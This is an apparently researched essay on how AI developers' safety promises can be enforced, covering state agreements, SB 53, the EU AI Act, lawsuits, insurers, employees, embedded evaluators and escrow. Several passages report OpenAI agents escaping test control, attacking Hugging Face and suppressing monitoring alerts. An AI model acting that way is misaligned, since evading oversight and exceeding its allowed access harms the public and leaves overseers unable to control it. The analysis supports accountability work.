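Attorneys general sue on the public's behalf and, unlike stockholders, have no investment to lose when a court delays a model. Regulators can enforce duties that a company never agreed to. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can also enforce the promises they obtained from OpenAI during its restructuring in October 2025.

### OpenAI's promises to two states

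According to Delaware News, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under Delaware law, and in OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, can therefore go to court for people who would probably not qualify as third-party beneficiaries. She obtained nearly the same terms as California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who put his in a signed memorandum with OpenAI's nonprofit.

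The memorandum with the California Attorney General protects the safety committee's powers. It also requires senior people from the company to be available to meet his office every quarter, and the company to report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission. At least one director besides Zico Kolter had to sit only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026. Not For Private Gain noted in September that OpenAI had not yet named this second director, and that the two directors it added in July sat on both boards.

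The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice of a new mission, a change of control of the company, a cut in the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, or a move of either organization's headquarters out of California. The 21 days don't start until the notice contains all the material facts, and Bonta can hire experts to study it at the nonprofit's expense.

The rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues is not on that list. The memorandum states that the company's charter contains the rule, but includes no separate promise to keep it there. If OpenAI removed the rule, it could argue that the statement was true when it signed. Bonta would have a good reply, because the terms follow the words "It is therefore agreed" and he relied on them when he decided not to object. The wording is firmer on the safety committee, which "has and will continue to have" the authority to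 halt releases, although the nonprofit need only give advance notice of material changes to that authority.

If OpenAI broke one of these terms, Bonta could sue the nonprofit in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalty, and California would struggle to prove that it had lost money, so he would probably ask the court to order compliance. His promise not to object depended on OpenAI giving him accurate information, so he could also argue that it had not done so. But a judge would be reluctant to unwind the completed restructuring now that investors have put money into the new company.

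The memorandum has no clause on amendment either, so Bonta and the nonprofit can presumably change it by mutual agreement, like any contract. OpenAI would have to persuade Jennings separately to relax the terms she obtained, so the terms both officials obtained are harder to drop than if only one had obtained them.

OpenAI may still try to loosen its memorandum with Bonta before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who raised this possibility, as saying that Sam Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". Others want the memorandum made stricter. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta in May to revisit it in light of evidence from Musk's trial.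 In November, Bonta sued OpenAI over its security failures. The lawsuit makes him less likely to relax the terms amicably, but it also gives the two sides a reason to negotiate, and a settlement could cover the memorandum.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI is keeping its promises. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that, when OpenAI made the agreements, it did not answer questions about what would keep the nonprofit independent. Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of the terms in September 2026 and could confirm that OpenAI was complying with five. It presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because it had seen no sign of a violation. The contract that gives the safety committee its right of approval is not public, so outsiders don't even know how the contract defines "safety and security".

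### What SB 53 makes unlawful

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers whether or not they have an agreement with the state. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, such as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards and using outside evaluators. SB 53 lets each developer decide what those approaches are.

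Suppose the developer in the running example puts its audit promise in this framework and then releases the model without the audit. That is now unlawful, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Late amendments to the bill reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law doesn't define a single violation, so the developer could owe more than $1 million in total, but it would take a hundred maximum penalties to cancel the $100 million gain from early release.

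An order to stop the release would matter more. SB 53 does not expressly let the attorney general ask for one, but it preserves remedies under other laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices, so the attorney general could argue that breaking SB 53 is such a practice and ask for an injunction.

The developer can avoid the violation by first deleting the word "outside" from its framework. If it makes a material modification, it has to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025). The attorney general can't define the term by regulation, because the legislature took that power out of the bill, as its sponsor, Scott Wiener, explained in a hearing transcribed by CalMatters.

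The 30 days run from the change, so the developer could delete the word on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish its reasons on 31 March. The public would probably learn something sooner, because the developer has to publish a transparency report by the time of release that summarizes how far outside evaluators were involved. But if the report came out on 2 March, people could already download the weights.

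The duty to justify a change also gives the attorney general a little power over amendments. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If a developer dropped an audit and said it had become unnecessary, while its own tests showed the opposite, the attorney general could sue over that explanation. It would be lawful for the developer to explain honestly that it dropped the audit because rivals no longer wait for theirs.

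### One policy for the law, another for the public

A developer can also keep its firmer promises out of the framework that SB 53 covers. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI did something similar in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI works with third parties to evaluate models under its older Preparedness Framework, but according to Not For Private Gain, it only "may solicit and obtain input" from them under the new one, which also doesn't require OpenAI to stop further development once a model reaches a critical capability.

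Anthropic therefore probably did not violate SB 53 when it withdrew its promise to pause. The promise was in the voluntary policy, and even if it had been in the compliance framework, the law would have let Anthropic remove it by publishing the new text with a justification.

Voluntary policies arguably count as frontier AI frameworks too. SB 53 defines such a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which fairly describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic would answer that it published a different document to comply with the law, and that a company should not face penalties for promising more than the law requires. A court might well agree, since such penalties would discourage voluntary promises. But the ban on misleading statements also applies beyond compliance documents. If a developer announced that it was following its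 voluntary policy while ignoring it, the attorney general could sue over the announcement.

A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard it can be to establish a breach. In February 2026, OpenAI classed the model as highly capable in cybersecurity and released it without the full safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) that critics thought the Preparedness Framework required. According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found no ambiguity. No independent body could settle the question before the release. Three months later, OpenAI published its narrower framework. The timing may be a coincidence, but the new framework leaves the attorney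 general less wording of this kind to enforce.

The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53's lack of fixed standards, arguing that the technology changes too quickly for legislators to choose good ones. That is a fair reason to let developers revise their frameworks, but it does not explain why a developer should be able to act on a weaker framework before publishing it.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

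New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company could have violated it as of December 2026. Gallagher criticises both states' laws because they leave the standards and most of the checking to the companies, and do nothing to stop companies from weakening their commitments.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, which would make breaches easier to discover but would do less to stop a company from amending its commitments. Gallagher points out that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework is easy to follow. An auditor can prevent a company from lowering its standards only if someone other than the company sets them.

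The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their own policies contain. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to do this, and companies that sign it agree to write and follow a safety framework. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. If a developer weakened its framework so much that it no longer dealt with a serious risk, the European Commission could treat the weaker framework as evidence of a violation, and the developer could not use the amendment as a defence.

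The possible fines are also much larger. The Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, six times what early release is worth in the running example. But the Commission can choose a far smaller fine, and it must first decide what counts as an adequate response to a systemic risk. Its power to impose these fines began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will use that power.

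### Suing over deception and danger

A state can also sue a company for misleading the public, even if no law required the company to make a safety promise. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 over the dangers of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. Uthmeier also wants to hold Altman personally liable.

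California's suit of 16 November, over the July attack on Hugging Face, bears more directly on safety commitments. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

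Bonta sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claimed that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. The complaint's title page cites the statutes behind these two claims but not SB 53 or the memorandum. The older laws have some advantages for Bonta. Under SB 53, he would have had to connect the attack to a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Unfair Competition Law also lets him ask for an injunction directly.

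The nuisance claim does not depend on any promise. A judge would weigh the harm from OpenAI's testing against its social value, and the result would be much the same whether OpenAI had promised careful testing, withdrawn that promise or never made one. This makes nuisance one of the few legal claims that a company can't avoid by amending its policy. But the state has to show a real danger to the public, which is easier once agents have broken into another company. A resident who feared an unaudited model would find it hard to interest a prosecutor before anything had happened.

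A developer can avoid both the deception claim and a claim by misled investors by openly dropping its promise before breaking it. The state could still sue if the developer hid the change, kept advertising the old promise or gave false reasons for the change.

The penalties may also be small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that OpenAI has told the state it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The court could instead count each person misled by a false statement, which might make the total far larger. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct, which could cost it more than the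 penalties. In the running example, a court that took away the whole $100 million gain would leave the developer no financial reason to release early.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive practices, has opened an inquiry into AI companies. It ordinarily cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. A company bound by such an order, or by a court's injunction in a state case, cannot change it on its own. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor every test of a dangerous model, its board could not remove that duty by rewriting a policy and would have to persuade the judge to change the order.

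The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. But a company that falsely told the public it was following the accord might still face a deception claim.

### Why an official may not enforce a promise

Bonta opened his investigation in September and sued two months later, which is quick for a state but was still four months after the attack. A developer that released a model three months early would have had its full head start by then. Jennings's review of OpenAI's restructuring took more than a year, with help from outside lawyers and an investment bank.

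Specialist staff would help. According to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta planned in late 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Even a capable team would have many other cases to handle, and it would be checking companies that employ some of the best researchers in the field.

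Officials also depend on the companies for evidence. The memorandum entitles Bonta to timely information about OpenAI's operations, but after the attack he had to use subpoenas. His office says in the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) adds that his office doesn't know how far the problem extends, because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. Several other states have also jointly demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

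SB 53 gives officials some ways to learn about incidents and violations. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Employees who work on the risk of such incidents can report violations to the attorney general and sue if the company retaliates, but this protection does not cover contractors. OpenAI's experience also suggests that a company may fail to report an incident because it hasn't noticed it. OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

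A company's disclosures can also be used against it. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed, and may advise them to publish less about their own failures.

A state's interests are also mixed. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. OpenAI's first term in the memorandum is a promise to keep its headquarters in California, and *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists that promise alongside safety among the concessions the California Attorney General obtained. Jobs and tax revenue are legitimate concerns for a state official, but a company can also offer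 them in return for a waiver when it cannot lawfully offer the official money.

An attorney general who sues can also settle. A settlement may include a court order that binds the company for years, or it may consist mainly of a payment to the state. If it is mainly a payment, the company has in effect bought a waiver for what it has already done, and the people in danger had no say in the price. Having many enforcers limits what a company can gain this way, because a settlement with one state does not ordinarily bind the others. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT before California brought its case, according to the Associated Press.

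Elections and new laws can also weaken enforcement. A new attorney general may agree to end the memorandum or bring fewer cases under SB 53. Federal law takes precedence over SB 53, and Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a developer could escape part of the law by agreement with one agency, without an act of Congress or California's consent.

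The table shows which of these powers reach a breach and which reach an amendment.

| Public power | Breach | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware | Yes, through a lawsuit; California's sets no penalty | Partly: notice of certain changes, but no veto |
| SB 53 | Yes, for the framework that the law covers; up to $1 million per violation | No, if the developer publishes the change with an honest justification |
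| RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | No barrier, on Gallagher's reading |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits make a breach easier to discover | Little effect if auditors apply the company's own standards |
| EU AI Act | Yes, where the conduct also violates the Act | Partly: a weaker framework may itself violate the Act |
| Deception law | Yes, if the company misled people | Only if the company hid the change or misrepresented it |
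| Public nuisance law | Yes, if the conduct endangers the public | Yes, because the claim does not depend on a promise |
| Court order or injunction | Yes, with penalties for disobeying it | Yes, because the company can't change the order alone |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No | No |

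## Who else could be given enforcement rights?

Residents usually have no right to enforce a safety commitment, most stockholders gain when a company ignores one, and attorneys general have many other cases. A company or a legislature could give the right to someone else. A good enforcer would pass four tests:

1. It loses something it cares about if the company breaks the promise.
2. It can see a breach in time to act.
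3. It can afford to act.
4. The company cannot easily pay or press it to waive the promise.

Tallarita thinks the ideal arrangement would stay in force even if the people who made the commitment left or changed their minds. An enforcer's willingness to refuse a waiver therefore matters as much as its ability to sue.

| Candidate | Loses from a breach? | Can see it? | Can afford to act? | Hard to pay or press? |
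|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Yes, if it must pay victims anyway | Yes, if the policy requires reports | Yes | No; it can charge more instead |
| Lender | Slightly | Yes, if the loan requires reports | Yes | No; lenders often waive terms for a fee |
| Large customer | Only its own losses | Rarely before release | Yes | No; it may want the model early |
| Government buyer | Partly | If the contract gives it access | Yes | Partly; officials can't take payment |
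| Employees | Mixed; many own shares | Yes | Rarely | No; the company can dismiss them |
| Rival developer | Yes, it loses business | Rarely | Yes | No; both may want to drop their promises |
| Named charity | Its mission suffers | Only with access | If it has enough funding | Partly |
| Embedded evaluator | Its mission or reputation may suffer | Within the agreed scope | Some can | No, while the company controls its access |
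| Citizen suing for the state | Not necessarily, but gains by suing | If an insider | If the penalty is large | Yes, if officials must consent to dismissal |

### Insurers, lenders and customers

An insurer can make the audit a condition of its policy and ask for the auditor's report before it covers a model. Whether it would insist on the audit depends on what it owes after a breach. In the running example, suppose the insurer expects claims of 40 from an audited model and 100 from an unaudited one. If it must pay victims either way, release before the audit costs it an extra 60. But if it can refuse to pay because the developer broke a condition, the breach saves it the 40 it expected to pay, and victims lose the insurance money. An insurer is therefore a better enforcer when it must pay victims whatever its customer did, as motor insurers must in many countries.

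Even then, an insurer makes money by accepting risks for a price, so it could raise the premium by 80 and let the developer skip the audit. Its losses also stop at the policy's limit. If a policy covers $500 million and a model might do $50 billion of damage, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other 99%.

Lenders have less at stake. Loan agreements usually contain covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will run its business. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can often demand early repayment. Suppose a bank has lent a developer $1 billion and would recover half of it in a bankruptcy, and an unaudited release makes bankruptcy half a percentage point more likely. The release adds $2.5 million to the bank's expected loss, so the bank would waive a covenant against it in return for part of the developer's $100 million gain. When several banks share a loan,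 a majority by value can usually waive most covenants for all of them.

Some loans charge a higher interest rate when the borrower misses an environmental target. If a developer's loan did the same for a missed audit, the bank would earn more interest after a breach.

The richest developers may not need to accept such terms. Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's first filing that the company had $131 billion on hand. It had also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Its suppliers therefore have more influence over it than most banks would, but they also earn more when Anthropic trains more models.

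A large customer can write the audit into its purchase contract and cancel if the developer skips it. A hospital that runs its software on the model would suffer if the model failed, but not if someone used it to attack a power grid in another country. Many customers also want new models quickly and would trade the audit for a discount or early access.

A government buyer has broader interests, and its officials cannot lawfully accept payment for a waiver. It may also have enough bargaining power to see the test results. But the agency that buys a model usually wants to use it. If a defence ministry waives an audit to get a model three months sooner, everyone else loses the audit's protection too.

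### Employees

Employees are well placed to notice that a developer is about to skip an audit. California's SB 53 protects some of them when they report violations, but it does not let them ask a judge to stop a release. An employment contract could give them more power, for example by letting researchers resign and keep their unvested shares if the company releases a model without the promised audit. Many executives already have a similar right if the company demotes them or cuts their pay.

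Suppose 200 researchers each have $2 million of unearned shares. If more than a quarter of them used this right, the company would have to hand over more than $100 million of stock and would lose those researchers. That could deter an early release without anyone having to sue. The company could still ask each researcher to give up the right in return for a bonus or a promotion, and someone who refused might worry about the next round of dismissals.

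That worry is realistic. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If employees don't know why a colleague was dismissed, even a justified dismissal can discourage them from reporting a breach.

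### Rivals that make promises to each other

Two developers could promise each other that they will have every model audited. If one skipped an audit and launched early, the other would have a reason to sue, because it would lose customers, and it would have the money to do so. Such a contract also reduces the fear that a careful developer will fall behind.

But the developers might both prefer to drop the audits. Suppose if they both skipped one, neither would gain a lead, but each would save 20 by launching sooner. They could then release each other from the promise without either paying anything, so mutual promises protect the public only while at least one developer wants to enforce them.

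The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race that shows when such a contract could help. In one version, both players would rather pause but each fears the other won't, so an enforceable promise could reassure them. In another, the leader pauses while the laggard rushes to catch up. A contract helps little in that case because the laggard doesn't want to sign it.

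Antitrust law is a further obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because competitors cannot justify a restraint under the Act by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An agreement between developers to slow down would have a similar problem. If it were illegal, a court would not enforce it, and customers could sue the developers for three times their losses.

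Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers can discuss joint limits on the pace of progress. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his proposal within hours. The Justice Department could promise not to sue, but customers and states still could, so full protection would need a statute. In November, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) was still advising companies on those risks.

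The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that limits on pace would protect Anthropic and other large companies from newcomers, who could not bear the added burdens. The objection is strongest against an agreement to release fewer models, which resembles a cartel cutting its output. Developers that agreed only to use outside auditors would still compete on price, quality and how quickly they could pass the audits. A newcomer might struggle to pay for an audit, but the agreement could exempt small models.

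Promises about audits are also easier to check than promises to limit AI progress. The New Indian Express compares such limits with the nuclear test ban treaty of 1963, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Similarly, nobody outside a data centre can see how fast a model is improving itself, but a rival can at least ask to see an auditor's certificate.

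### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei promised them desks, badges, company computers and access like that of Anthropic's own risk teams. The evaluators could publish their conclusions without editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Sam Altman responded that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-level access.

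Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking a right to approve whole reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic announced terms close to Amodei's pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk teams, excluding customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material.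 Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, are narrower. Apollo has a team of six for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may speak to. Transluce has six weeks and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the work but concludes that it falls well short of Altman's pledge. He points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so they could miss a breach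 even if they do all their work well.

None of these accounts mentions any right beyond access and publication. An evaluator who learned that a developer was about to skip an audit might be able to warn the public, but could not delay the release, ask a judge to stop it or refuse a waiver. METR could perhaps sue if Anthropic withheld access it had promised by contract, but the lawsuit would protect METR's work and would not stop Anthropic from dropping the audit.

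The legislation that Anthropic supports would not give evaluators such a right either. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that developers have at least one independent evaluator publish a review. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises a later proposal by Amodei in which licensed outside organisations could test models, but the government would decide whether to block a model.

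Evaluators also have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face, stood by their findings but told Reuters that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in future had influenced what they wrote and redacted. A right to sue would make this problem worse if the company could respond by not renewing the evaluator's access. An evaluator with enforcement rights therefore needs a long fixed term or access guaranteed by statute.

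METR has gained much more freedom to disclose what it finds, though. When it first tested GPT-4 and Claude, it had no right to tell outsiders its findings. In 2025, it still had to submit a review of OpenAI's methods to the company for approval (METR 2025). Its current agreement with Anthropic would let it tell a court or an attorney general much more. An evaluator that cannot sue could still supply evidence of a breach to someone who can sue but cannot see the breach.

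### A charity named in the contract

A charity or research body could hold enforcement rights as a named beneficiary of a contract. If the contract stated that the organization could sue and that nobody could change the promise without its consent, the organization would avoid the main difficulty the public faces in beneficiary law. It could also sign the contract as a party. Its performance interest would lie in avoiding the damage that a dangerous release would do to its mission.

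Some organisations of this kind could afford a lawsuit. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, although the money was for research. A smaller charity might need a legal fund that the developer could not withdraw.

Even a sincere charity may sell its consent. Suppose a developer offers it a $50 million donation to allow one unaudited release, and the charity thinks preventing that release is worth $30 million of its budget. It could conclude that the donation would save more lives than the audit. The state attorney general, who oversees charities, might see nothing wrong with a gift that the charity spends on safety research. The contract therefore has to forbid donations in return for consent, including donations that arrive a year later or go to an affiliated group.

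Even without any payment, an overseer can be captured, meaning that it gradually comes to favour the company it oversees, often because the two share staff, friends or funders. The American Conservative alleges that METR is too close to Anthropic, citing METR's links to Open Philanthropy, which it says helps to fund METR. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties do not show that METR has softened a report, and METR has published weaknesses that its staff found in Anthropic's monitoring. But the family connection would be harder to defend if METR could waive Anthropic's promises.

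Commercial ties are a more ordinary danger. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer while doing other significant business with it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially independent. A contract could hold an enforcer to the same standard, and bar its senior staff from working for the developer for some years after they leave.

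### Bonds, escrow and the rule against penalties

A developer could also put money at risk. It might place $150 million in escrow, where a neutral agent would hold it and pay it to a named recipient if the developer released a model without the audit. Or it might buy a bond, under which another company, the surety, promises to pay. The surety normally recovers the money from the developer, so it has little reason to care about the audit unless the developer goes bankrupt.

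American courts may refuse to enforce such a payment. Under section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, parties can agree in advance on compensation for a breach, but the amount must be reasonable compared with the expected or actual loss. Courts treat an unreasonably large amount as a penalty and won't enforce it. The section also limits payments under a bond to the loss from the breach. The reasoning is that contracts should compensate people and private parties should not punish each other. An unaudited release might cost outsiders $300 million, but a charity that receives the escrow money has lost almost nothing itself, so a court could easily see $150 million as a penalty.

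This uncertainty weakens the deterrent. If there is a 40% chance that a court will strike down the payment and award nothing, a payment of 150 costs the developer only 90 on average, less than the 100 it gains by releasing early. The parties could raise the payment above 167 to compensate, but a court is more likely to see a larger payment as a penalty.

English law is more flexible. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who overstayed by nearly an hour in a free car park. The company managing the car park had lost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in making drivers leave on time, and the charge was not out of all proportion to that interest. A safety charity could similarly argue that it has a legitimate interest in the audit itself.

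The more serious weakness is that the recipient has the same reason to sell a waiver as the investor with a penalty clause. Escrow works better when the money goes to someone who cannot waive the promise.

Legislatures can avoid the penalty rule by requiring a bond. American coal companies must post one before starting a surface mine, to pay for restoring the land. The regulator returns the money in stages as the work is done, and only after public notice. People whose interests would suffer can object and ask for a hearing. A similar law for AI could stop a developer and an official from quietly agreeing to release a bond.

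### Citizens who sue for the state

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to deal with fraud by companies that supplied the Union army. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf. The plaintiff files the case in secret and gives the evidence to the Justice Department, which has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over. A company found liable owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The plaintiff receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered, depending mainly on whether the government took over the case.

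The plaintiff doesn't need to have been harmed. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that the government in effect transfers part of its own claim to the person suing. That share of the claim gives insiders a reason to come forward. Brian Markus, a former cybersecurity manager at the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, accused the company of misleading the government about its security. Aerojet settled in 2022 for $9 million, and Markus received $2.61 million of it.

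The Act also limits private waivers. Its text allows a private suit to be dismissed only if the court and the Attorney General consent in writing and give their reasons. Appeals courts disagree about how long the Attorney General's consent is required. In California's circuit, it is required only while the government is deciding whether to take over the suit, though the government can object to later settlements. In the circuit that includes Texas, the government can veto a settlement at any time. California's circuit has also refused to enforce a waiver that an employee signed before suing, because the government had not known about his allegations.

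An AI company that sells to the government could already face such a lawsuit if it demanded payment while hiding that it had skipped a required audit. But the lawsuit can succeed only if the broken term mattered to the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court has said that if the government keeps paying after it learns of a breach, that is strong evidence that the term did not matter. A company could therefore protect itself by admitting the breach to an agency that would keep paying for the model anyway.

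A state could extend the idea to safety commitments that do not involve government purchases. Suppose a statute set a $200 million penalty for releasing a model without a promised audit and gave a quarter of it to whoever brought the case. An employee with a 20% chance of winning could expect $10 million on average, enough to justify $1 million in legal costs. Under SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, even an employee who was certain to win would not sue, because a quarter of the penalty would be only $250,000, less than the legal costs.

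If the developer offered the employee $15 million to drop the case, more than the employee expects to win, that would end an ordinary lawsuit. Under the proposed statute, the attorney general would also have to consent, and the state would be giving up an expected $30 million. The developer could try to pay the employee before any case began, but any other employee could still sue, so it would have to buy the silence of everyone who knew.

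Rewards also attract weak cases. California's Proposition 65 requires warnings about certain chemicals. Anyone can sue to enforce it after giving officials 60 days' notice, and can keep a quarter of any penalty. Businesses have long complained that some plaintiffs search for missing labels and settle quickly for legal fees. An AI statute could reduce nuisance suits by allowing only one case per violation, making plaintiffs pay the defendant's costs in frivolous cases, and restricting claims to facts that a judge can check easily, such as whether a certificate exists.

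It could also let officials dismiss weak cases. The False Claims Act lets the federal government do this over the plaintiff's objection, once the plaintiff has had a chance for a hearing. Requiring official consent protects the public from a plaintiff who sacrifices its interests for personal gain, but an official with the power to dismiss cases can also end a strong one as a favour to the company.

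Federal lawsuits of this kind also face a constitutional challenge. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that private plaintiffs under the Act exercise government power without a proper appointment, although several appeals courts had earlier upheld the Act. The federal rule on appointments would not apply to a state statute. But penalties under a state statute would still punish a release that has already happened, and a case that stays secret for 60 days won't stop a launch next week.

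### A clause that combines them

No single candidate passes all four tests, but a contract can combine several. The following draft gives enforcement rights to a charity and a state attorney general, both of whom sign it. An embedded evaluator would give them information. In return for the developer's promise, the charity agrees to review each audit certificate.

1. **Promise.** The developer will not release a covered model, directly or through an affiliate, until the named auditor certifies that it has passed the tests listed in this contract.
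2. **Notice.** At least 30 days before release, the developer will publish the certificate and send it to both holders. The evaluator may tell either holder about any planned release without one.
3. **Holders.** The charity and the attorney general may each enforce this clause alone, from the day of signing.
4. **Court orders.** If there is no valid certificate, a court may forbid the release or order the developer to withdraw the model. If the developer releases it deliberately, the court may make it pay its profit to the state. The developer will not ask a holder to post more than $10,000 as security for an order.
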